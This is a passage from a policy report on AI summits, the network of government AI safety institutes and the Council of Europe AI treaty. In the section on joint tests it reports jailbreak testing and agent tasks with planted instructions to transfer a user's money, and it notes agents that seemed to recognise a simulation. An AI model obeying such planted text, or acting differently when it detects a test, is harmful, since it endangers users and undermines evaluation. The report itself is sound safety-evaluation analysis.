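The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), issued in Paris 265 days after the Seoul summit, contains no thresholds and no proposals for any. In its one short paragraph on trust and safety, the signatories praise the first two summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. The statement came out the day after the companies' deadline but does not mention which companies had met it. The signatories undertook to keep addressing one specific risk, to the integrity of information, and did not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

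Lawmakers have since set some rules for companies' safety frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the EU, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the regulator a framework that meets set criteria. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the whole code, xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The Future of Life Institute observed that companies published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached.

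The Seoul promise to publish has become a legal duty for some companies. The EU code and California's law both leave the choice of threshold largely to the company, and neither sets a common level. The EU code requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, while California requires a developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds. A company can now face a fine in California for breaking its own rules, which gives it a reason to write rules that are easy to comply with.

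### Paris: a broader statement without the US and UK

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, dropping "safety" from the title. The signatories listed six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, ethical and safe; innovation without excessive market concentration; good effects on jobs; environmental sustainability; and international cooperation. They also reaffirmed their commitment to start the UN scientific panel and dialogue.

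Some of this came with practical projects. Nine countries, among them France, India, Kenya and Nigeria, launched a platform to support AI in the public interest. The summit was the first of the series to discuss AI's energy use, and the signatories welcomed an observatory on the subject with the International Energy Agency. They also backed a network of observatories to track AI's effects on work. These are reasonable projects for governments, and none depends on what frontier developers do next.

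In its same-day report, *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025), The Brussels Times counted 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission, as signatories to the Paris summit's statement. An early list of signatories reaches 58 only by including Estonia twice. The total later rose to 61, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. China signed, but the United States and Britain, the first two countries to announce AI safety institutes, did not.

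The United States objected to regulation in general, while Britain objected that the declaration did too little. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry, and insisted that AI must stay free from ideological bias. Vance also cautioned against cheap technology from authoritarian states, weeks after DeepSeek's free model had contributed to a 17% fall in the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. A spokesman for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security.

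Vance's objection does not fit the statement very well, because the statement calls for openness, inclusion and sustainability but regulates nobody. The new US administration disliked its direction more than any specific duty. The US and UK governments had both changed hands since Seoul, and much of the political interest in the thresholds their predecessors had promised to work on was gone.

### New Delhi: more countries, no binding steps

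India's AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed* (2026). The New Delhi Declaration is dated 19 February, and the Indian government announced the first endorsements on 21 February. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) puts the initial total at 86 countries and two international organisations. Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined soon afterwards. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

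The declaration was a diplomatic success in terms of how many countries endorsed it. The United States and Britain again joined China in endorsing it, and Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel did so too. Of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, only Nigeria and Turkey did not endorse this one.

The text has seven themes, which the Indian hosts called chakras: skills, access for social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, sharing AI resources, and economic growth. For most of them, the signatories "take note of" or "recognize" a new initiative, such as a charter on spreading access to AI or a shared collection of tools for making it trustworthy. The document is short but uses the word "voluntary" ten times. On security, the signatories recognised the importance of industry-led voluntary measures and suitable policy frameworks. They set no thresholds and named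 no severe risks.

Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which accompanied the declaration, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). They agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, so that governments can follow the effects on jobs and skills. They also agreed to test their models in more languages and cultural settings.

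Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called these safety commitments. That label is generous, because DGA Group, a consultancy, observed that safety was not a core theme of the summit. The promise on languages is relevant to safety, though, because a company that tests its safeguards only in English learns little about how they work in Bengali or Swahili. The ministers in Seoul had already mentioned the need for testing that reflects linguistic diversity. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, consider the New Delhi promise the first commitment of its kind and the result of years of research and advocacy. It could matter more to the billions of people who don't use AI in English than a threshold that a company has set for itself.

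However, the companies' promises were much easier to keep than those made in Seoul. Publishing usage statistics and running more tests costs money, but neither requires a company to hold back a model it wants to sell, as the Seoul commitments could.

### Longer gaps and a wider agenda

The next summit is due in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Each gap between summits, measured from opening day to opening day, is longer than the one before.

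| Summit | Opening date | Days since previous opening | Countries behind the main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 1 November 2023 | – | 28, later 29 |
| Seoul | 21 May 2024 | 202 | 27 (ministerial statement) |
| Paris | 10 February 2025 | 265 | 58, later 61 |
| New Delhi | 16 February 2026 | 371 | 86, later 90 |
| Geneva | 21 June 2027 (planned) | 490 | – |

The New Delhi summit can be given more than one opening date. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gave the planned dates as 19 and 20 February. Counting from the 19th makes the last two gaps 374 and 487 days, which makes no important difference.

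The steady slowdown appears only if Seoul is counted, and its hosts planned it as a smaller, partly virtual meeting between two full summits. Without Seoul, the gaps are 467, 371 and 490 days. Five dates are not enough to conclude that governments are losing interest at a measurable rate. A meeting every twelve to sixteen months is also normal for diplomacy, especially with some 90 countries to accommodate.

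If promises fall due at the next summit, as those made in Seoul did, a long gap between summits has the drawback of pushing back the deadline. Companies and ministers had 265 days to deliver on their Seoul promises, while anyone who made the same kind of promise in New Delhi would have 490.

The change of subject is easier to establish than the slowdown. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, describes a shift from existential risk at Bletchley to the real-world impact of AI in New Delhi. One can see this as a loss of purpose, since governments first used the summits to discuss the dangers of the most capable models, and by the fourth they had stopped asking developers to accept any restraints. Nobody used Paris or New Delhi to hold to account the eight signatories that had not published safety frameworks, although publication was the only promise with a deadline.

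The more charitable interpretation is that the agenda changed because the membership did. Most of the 90 countries in New Delhi have no frontier developer to restrain. Their more pressing questions are whether their people can afford AI, whether it works in their languages and what it will do to their jobs. Summits that ignored these questions would have had little claim to represent the world. Broad participation may also help later, because a government that has taken part for years is easier to bring into a serious agreement than one that never has.

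Wider membership explains much of the vagueness, since a text that Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Israel, China and the United States can all endorse is unlikely to commit any of them to much. But it can't explain what happened to the thresholds. The 27 countries that promised in Seoul to work on them were a small group, without China, that included the home governments of most leading developers. They could have continued among themselves as the summits grew, without anyone else's permission. The more likely causes are the changes of government in Washington and London and a growing fear of falling behind.

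The 27 countries could still resume work on thresholds before the Geneva summit. Thresholds agreed only among them would not cover DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, and American companies would object to this, since they have made their own offers to pause conditional on China. China has signed the main declaration at both summits since Seoul, so those larger meetings may have helped by bringing China in, if someone now proposes a threshold.

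## The network of government AI safety institutes

The Seoul summit also produced a promise to link governments' AI testing bodies, and governments kept this one within half a year.

Technical staff at AI safety institutes study what advanced AI models can do, how their safeguards fail and what harm could follow. Much of their work is evaluation, in which they give a model a set of tasks, such as finding a flaw in software or answering a request for help with a crime, and score its responses. They also do research and write guidance for others who test models. Most institutes are not regulators, but the EU's AI Office, which does the same kind of testing, also supervises companies under the AI Act.

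### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Britain launched what the UK government calls the world's first AI safety institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and the United States announced its own there. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that does not regulate companies. Japan and Singapore founded institutes in the following months, and the EU set up a safety unit in its new AI Office. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, notes that some of these bodies were already cooperating in pairs. In April 2024, for example, the EU and the United States announced that theirs would develop tools together.

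On 21 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network" in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They said this "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building evaluations together. This was a public call, one of the five milestones.

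The network launched in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. Its mission statement is dated 21 November, 184 days after the call, but NIST's *FACT SHEET* of 20 November reported that all the members had already agreed to it. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but did not become individual members, while Kenya joined without having signed it. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted that China was missing, although it had attended the Bletchley summit.

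The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four areas of work in its mission statement: research, common testing practices, shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and including countries at every level of development. Each area is a plan, qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The members also agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including transparency and reproducibility. Governments and philanthropies pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content.

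The network's members have presented joint work at five gatherings in twenty months. They held the last three alongside machine learning conferences, which the researchers they need already attend.

| Gathering | Date | Joint work |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 20–21 November 2024 | Mission statement, first joint test |
| Paris | 11–12 February 2025 | Lessons from the second joint test |
| Vancouver | July 2025 | Third joint test, research agenda on AI-generated content |
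| San Diego | December 2025 | New name, points of consensus (published February 2026) |
| Seoul | July 2026 | First best-practice document |

### Three joint tests

The network started work before it had a mission statement. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the members knew that two of their three public benchmarks were probably so easy that good models would get similar scores. They mainly wanted to learn what happens when several governments test the same model.

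The three governments got different scores for the model. On school maths problems, Singapore first measured 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams reviewed each other's code and traced the differences to how long an answer they had allowed and how their software extracted the result from it. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On a reading test with some unanswerable questions, Britain scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7. No team had made a mistake this time, but the American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving the instructions.

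A nine-point gap on a reading test is harmless, but it shows why the thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul would have been hard to apply. If a threshold had fallen between 73 and 83, one government would have found the model above it and another below it.

For the second test, Singapore and Japan led a study of whether safeguards work in languages other than English. The members tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, again models with downloadable weights, in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average,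 and 73.7% of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, where only about half of at least one model's answers were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, results were worse in English than in other languages.

The members also had another AI model grade the answers. It disagreed with the human reviewers in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Most often, they disagreed because the AI grader accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. In one case, a user wanted to run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The tested model explained the sample requirements and suggested asking a lawyer. The AI grader accepted this answer, but the human reviewer did not.

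Translation also caused problems. Canada's reviewers, who handled Cantonese, found that one prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was no longer a valid test because the poem's copyright in Canada had expired in 2016.

Britain led a second strand, on cybersecurity, with 800 attempts at one set of tasks and 130,000 at another. Yet the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' summary presented in Paris, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), warned against treating the results as a sign that any system was unsafe or fit for release. Vij and colleagues name the two models in the language study but do not say which score belongs to which model, so neither developer had to account for the lower score.

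The third test covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, and an agent passed by refusing. Others were harmless, but the file or web page the agent had to read contained a planted instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. Still others were vague or had a hidden risk, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

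*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other, far below the rates for ordinary conversation in the second test. The models and tasks were different, so this is weak evidence that agents are harder to make safe. The pass rate also reflects incompetence as well as danger, because an agent that could not work its tools on the vague tasks was counted as a failure. In English, agents failed to execute about 30% of harmless tasks. In at least seven English cases, the agents appeared to realise that they were in a simulation. One of them filled in an application with a fake identity and then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

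AI graders did worse here than in the second test. According to UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, they disagreed with humans in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were usually too lenient. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office, which ran the cybersecurity strand, found faults in the test environment in 13–40% of the tasks that agents failed. A low score on such a test may therefore understate what a model can do, which is a more dangerous error for a safety institute than overstating it.

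The first test took only weeks from start to publication. The members presented lessons from the second in Paris, 83 days after publishing the first, but without scores. Singapore posted the full version in June 2025, about four months after Paris, and Japan AISI's notice *共同テスト演習の評価レポートが公表されました* links to it. The third came out 156 days after the Paris presentation, on 17 July 2025, the date of the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The network gave no starting dates for the second and third tests, so their exact time from start to publication is unknown. The pace is still quick for nine or ten governments, and faster than that of the International AI Safety Report's yearly editions. The British and American accounts of the network's work in 2026 describe guidance and do not mention a fourth test.

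### What the best-practice document settles

The members turned their lessons into guidance in two steps. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points the members agreed on after San Diego and five open questions. The points of agreement were basic, such as that an evaluation needs a clear purpose, that others should be able to repeat it, and that its main findings should make sense to non-specialists. The Australian government released the full document on 24 July 2026, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). That was 610 days after the mission statement.

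NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), labelled with the network's new initials, advises independent testers who work for governments and businesses on automated evaluations that use existing benchmarks. Much of its advice addresses problems that arose in the joint tests. Testers should write down exactly what they want to measure and avoid benchmarks on which all the best models score highly. They should compare an AI grader with human judgement on a sample of answers, run each question several times and keep full records of their settings.

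The most specific rule concerns elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its real ability. Differences in elicitation separated the American and British scores in the first reading test. Testers may adjust their instructions on part of the questions, typically 70–80%, but must take the final score from a separate part they have not seen. Otherwise they risk tuning the instructions to the test. A government that received two reports following these rules could at least tell why their scores differed.

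The document omits much of what matters most at the frontier, including evaluations of agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of whether a model really helps people do harm, and measurements of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. The members suggest that much of the advice also applies to agents and point to guidance by others, including METR. But they had published their own agent test a year earlier, and by 2026 the leading companies were selling agents.

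The document also excludes the interpretation of results, although the mission statement listed shared approaches to interpreting tests as one of its four areas of work. This may be the hardest area to agree on, because deciding what a score means is close to deciding whether a model is safe enough, and governments have different laws and companies to protect. Without agreement on interpretation, governments that use a common method can compare scores but have no shared standard for which scores should cause concern.

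Some technical questions also remain open. The members do not know how to measure whether a model has detected a test if its answer does not mention it, or what a tester with little money should do first. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes have each published a paper on one of the open questions, and that the members plan to work on agents next. Each paper represents only the views of the institute that published it.

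### New names in London, Washington and San Diego

Three bodies dropped the word "safety" from their names in under a year. In February 2025, days after declining to sign the Paris statement, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. Ministers said it would concentrate on security risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

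The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to develop guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards. Within the network, it was to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and to advocate for US interests. By contrast, the members hoped in the network's mission statement that countries at all stages of development would share the benefits of AI.

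The United States was the network's first chair. After the San Diego meeting in December 2025, Britain became its coordinator and the network took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflects the members' evolving priorities and will help the science of evaluation keep pace with the technology. It mentions safety only in the network's old name, does not mention risk, and gives more space to public trust, innovation and jobs.

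"Measurement, evaluation and science" is a more accurate description of what the members had been doing than "safety" was. The network had concentrated on methods since its first test, when safety was still in its name, and it had warned against using the results to judge a release before any of the three changes. Critics can still reasonably see a retreat, because the governments gave up a name that stated the purpose of the testing, and the best-practice document presents evaluation largely as a way for businesses and governments to adopt AI with confidence.

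The United States also stayed in the network, though this had not been certain. Neither Seah and colleagues nor UK AISI lists it among the participants in the third joint test, but the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources records it at the directors' meeting in Vancouver that month. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and the best-practice document draws heavily on a draft guide by NIST. The network would have been worse off if it had kept its old name but lost the United States, which has most of the leading developers.

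By October 2026 the US centre, CAISI, had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name fits a wider official switch to the term "super intelligence", which *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) traces to President Trump. That month, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House.

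The criticism of the US centre is about its independence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the centre, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The same Associated Press story, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), describes a tiny body that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The Information's source, a White House official, pointed to coordination problems, and a government that takes AI seriously may well want its testers close to the president. However, testers who answer to political staff will find it harder to publish unwelcome results, and outsiders can't check results that aren't published.

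### Fast to set up, with no power over companies

Governments built the network in 184 days because they asked little of each other. Several of the institutes already existed, some had worked together, and no parliament had to approve anything. The ten members were also on friendly terms. China's participation would have slowed the talks, but without it, the home country of DeepSeek and Alibaba has no part in writing the testing methods. The members can still test Chinese models with public weights without permission.

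The network cannot require a company to hand over a model, see the model before release or delay its release. The first two joint tests used models that anyone could download. The mission statement does not oblige members to share what they learn at home or to act on a bad result.

A single institute can get much further by making its own agreements with developers. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). They allow the government to evaluate models before public release and to continue testing them afterwards. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may also provide versions with some or all safeguards removed, so that testers can see what the models can do without them.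 CAISI had made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. Together, the agreements gave CAISI, a small office, early access to the models of five leading developers, which the network has never had.

These agreements are still voluntary, and they let the centre examine a model but not stop its release. The Commerce Department relied instead on export control law to suspend Fable 5. The terms of cooperation can also change with the government, as the renegotiation showed, and may not be public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 without releasing it.

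The network's methods could still gain some force through members that have legal powers. For example, the EU's code of practice requires companies' evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and the AI Office could use the network's guidance to decide what those words mean. Technical guidance written by ten governments would then affect companies without a treaty, though only in Europe and only for the kinds of evaluation it covers.

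The network currently publishes its methods and findings, mostly from work on models that were already available. The American centre can examine models that nobody else outside the companies has seen, but it has stopped publishing its research. The other nine members have no right to its results, which the United States shares only "as appropriate" under the mission statement.

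## The Council of Europe's AI treaty, 2019 to 2026

The Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, would legally bind the states that ratify it, unlike the promises companies and governments made at the summits or the institute network's mission statement. Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, exactly five years after they agreed to look into the idea. By early December 2026, it had only two of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force.

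### Five years from the idea to the text

At a meeting in Helsinki on 17 May 2019, the Council of Europe's ministers agreed to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. On 11 September the organisation set up a committee, CAHAI, to study these questions. The Council of Europe's *CAHAI* dates the committee's feasibility study to 17 December 2020 and its paper on the possible elements of a legal framework to December 2021. A new committee, the CAI, then negotiated the treaty. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* lists the committee's first ten meetings, held from April 2022 to March 2024, which produced the final draft.

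| Step | Date | Days since previous step | Days since Helsinki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers agree to examine the idea | 17 May 2019 | – | – |
| Study committee set up | 11 September 2019 | 117 | 117 |
| Feasibility study | 17 December 2020 | 463 | 580 |
| First negotiating meeting | 4 April 2022 | 473 | 1,053 |
| Final draft | 14 March 2024 | 710 | 1,763 |
| Adoption | 17 May 2024 | 64 | 1,827 |
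| Opening for signature | 5 September 2024 | 111 | 1,938 |
| First ratification (EU) | 15 May 2026 | 617 | 2,555 |
| Second ratification (Bosnia and Herzegovina) | 28 October 2026 | 166 | 2,721 |

The treaty was adopted 1,710 days after the study committee, CAHAI, received its mandate, almost the same as the Budapest Convention's 1,738 days. More than half of that time had passed before the negotiators first met, and adoption took only 774 days from that meeting. The shorter figure is the fairer one to compare with the Budapest Convention, because the cybercrime committee had orders to draft a treaty from the start, while CAHAI could only study one.

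The negotiators met ten times, for a total of 33 days over almost two years, though some work continued between meetings. Their deadline was November 2023, but the full committee did not meet between 2 June and 24 October of that year. On 18 December, the Council of Europe (2023) published a draft that included the results of only the second of three readings, and governments could still object to any provision. The committee finished about four months late, a short delay for a treaty.

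Eleven non-member states took part in the negotiations, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). The EU also negotiated, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. China did not take part. Russia had a seat on the study committee, but the Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, less than three weeks before the negotiations began. Most of the remaining governments were on good terms but still struggled to agree on how to treat companies.

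### What parties have to do

Most of the treaty's duties require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures (Council of Europe, 2024). The word "maintain" makes these duties lighter than they sound. According to the explanatory report, a government can keep using suitable laws it already has, and administrative measures or non-binding guidance may also count. The drafters wanted governments to apply existing human rights to AI, from a system's design to its retirement, and did not intend to create new ones.

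Governments must protect human rights and democratic institutions, including the independence of the courts and people's ability to form opinions freely. They must also apply seven principles: human dignity, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation.

The rules on remedies are more concrete. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to help decide who receives a benefit, and the office turns someone down. If the system can significantly affect human rights, the government must ensure that officials document how they use it, that the applicant can find out enough to contest the decision, and that the applicant can complain to an authority. If the office's website has a chatbot, the office should make clear to applicants that it is a chatbot. However, each government decides what counts as a significant effect.

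Article 16 requires governments to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including continued monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, governments must require tests before a system's first use and again after major changes. They must also assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but each government decides which uses are unacceptable and what to do about them. The CAI later worked on HUDERIA, a non-binding method for risk assessment.

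Each party must have at least one independent body with enough power and money to oversee compliance at home. International supervision is weaker. Each party reports to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, but the conference's recommendations are not binding. There is no court to settle disputes, so the parties must use negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. A party can withdraw with three to four months' notice. Most enforcement would therefore have to come from national regulators and judges.

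### The dispute over private companies

During the talks, the United States pushed for a treaty that covered public bodies and let each country decide whether to cover companies. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies as well. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), which is made up of members of national parliaments, had always held that an AI treaty should include private actors.

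The negotiators compromised in Article 3. A party must apply the whole treaty to AI activities of public authorities and of companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's main duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, those other measures need not include new legislation and may be voluntary.

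A government could therefore try to meet a binding obligation by citing voluntary commitments such as those companies made in Seoul. It would have to argue that the commitments address risks to human rights, but no international body could overrule it.

Three signatories had made declarations about companies by 23 October 2026, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. Norway will apply the treaty's main duties to companies, and the EU will do the same through its AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying any. Most of the other signatories, including the United States and Britain, can wait until they ratify the treaty to make theirs.

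Switzerland shows how a government might combine the options. It is drafting a law with rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. But its digital advisory board's discussion of the treaty in February 2026 concentrated on codes of ethics, standards and voluntary declarations by individual industries, according to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026).

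The compromise is better than leaving companies out altogether, because every party must do something about them and say publicly what it is. The drafters expected governments that chose the looser option to do more over time. But PACE called on all member states to recognise, when they ratify, that the treaty applies fully to private actors, according to *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* by CAIDP, a group that campaigns for the treaty. PACE also accepted that the need to accommodate different legal and political traditions had made the text general and abstract.

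### National security, defence and unreleased models

A party does not have to apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security, whether a government agency or a company carries them out. These activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The treaty covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. If an intelligence agency and a hospital use the same model, only the intelligence work is exempt. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had wanted to limit governments' freedom to restrict the treaty on security grounds.

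The treaty does not cover national defence. The drafters copied the wording of this exclusion from the Council of Europe's statute, which puts defence outside the organisation's remit, so it is not another concession to military powers, although it looks like one. A treaty on military AI would need a different forum.

The exclusion for research gets less attention, though it matters more for frontier AI. The treaty does not apply to research and development on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could train a model, discover that it had dangerous abilities and keep working on it without the treaty applying. Once the company released the model, its design and development would, in principle, have to comply, but the risky work might be over by then.

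It is also unclear whether a model counts as "made available for use" when only the developer's own staff use it. The *International AI Safety Report* found that the public knows especially little about models used this way. The treaty calls for parties to exchange information about risks that arise in research, but only "as appropriate", and they can share only what companies have told them.

### How far it reaches frontier AI

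The ministers in Helsinki acted three and a half years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and CAHAI finished its feasibility study almost two years before the release. But eight of the ten negotiating meetings came after it, and the drafters took account of what had changed. They took their definition of an AI system from the OECD, which had revised it on 8 November 2023. It covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, decisions or "content", so it clearly includes chatbots and AI agents. If the committee had finished well before its deadline, it would have had to use the older definition. The treaty also requires governments to address the identification of AI-generated material.

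The explanatory report lists the Bletchley Declaration among the texts that inspired the negotiators, but they took little from it on severe risks. The treaty has no capability thresholds and no special duties for the most capable models. It doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control, the severe risks that ministers in Seoul promised to work on. The preamble encourages governments to consider wider effects on health, the environment and jobs, but doesn't oblige them to act on these.

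A willing government could still argue from the treaty's general wording that a model capable of helping terrorists make a pathogen threatens the right to life, and that Article 16 therefore requires testing before release. This reading is reasonable, and nothing in the treaty stops a government from going further than the text requires. But a government that preferred to do nothing could say it had assessed the risk and found existing measures adequate.

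The treaty's explanatory report comes closest to addressing the problem of controlling AI in its comment on human oversight. It recommends that AI systems that make or substantially inform decisions affecting human rights should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints they cannot override and should respond to their human operators. Many researchers working on loss of control want the same thing. However, the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, and nobody yet has a proven way to guarantee such constraints in the most capable models.

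The treaty's geographical reach is also limited so far. The EU has ratified it, and the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed. China, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates did not take part in the negotiations, so they cannot sign. They can join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if they are invited with the consent of every existing party.

### Five ratifications, at least three from member states

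Nine countries and the EU signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty in Vilnius on the day it opened for signature. Eunews reported that the Council's secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, hoped that day for quick ratifications. The first ratification came 617 days after the signing.

As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. Fifteen signatories are members of the Council of Europe, and five are other countries: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The remaining signatory, the EU, signed on behalf of its 27 member states, none of which has signed separately.

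The database was soon out of date, because Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified the treaty on 28 October 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). It had signed only 323 days earlier, on 9 December 2025 (Council of Europe, 2025). It ratified two other treaties on the same day, on trafficking in human organs and the protection of lawyers, so it may just have been processing several treaties together. The Council of Europe's list for November contains no further ratification of the AI treaty, and its treaty office's website showed none on 2 December.

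To enter into force, the treaty needs five signatories to ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina have ratified it, but only Bosnia and Herzegovina counts toward the three, because the EU itself is not a member state, although all 27 of its countries are. The treaty therefore needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from member states.

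Once the treaty has the required ratifications, it enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. If Norway and Iceland, both member states, ratify in the next few weeks and Japan follows on 15 January 2027, the three months will end on 15 April and the treaty will enter into force on 1 May 2027, 968 days after it opened for signature. If Canada and the United States ratified instead of Norway and Iceland, the treaty would still not be in force, because only one of its five ratifications would be from a member state.

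The treaty could enter into force on 1 April 2027 at the earliest, if three suitable ratifications arrive before the end of December 2026. That would be 938 days after it opened for signature, 13 fewer than the Budapest Convention took.

Late ratification can reflect legal preparation rather than a lack of interest. Switzerland signed in March 2025 and intends to ratify, but it wants to change its own law first. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence* gives the end of 2026 as the target for putting a bill out to consultation. *Artificial intelligence*, from the Swiss communications office OFCOM, now gives spring 2027, and the bill must then go through parliament. A government that expected to make no changes to its domestic law could ratify much sooner.

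The European Parliament gave its consent to the treaty by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under the proposed decision on EU Monitor, the EU would implement the treaty "exclusively through" the AI Act and other existing EU law. The treaty therefore adds almost nothing to what companies in the EU must already do. But the EU would be answerable to the treaty's other parties if it later weakened those rules.

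### Convention 108 and the case for general principles

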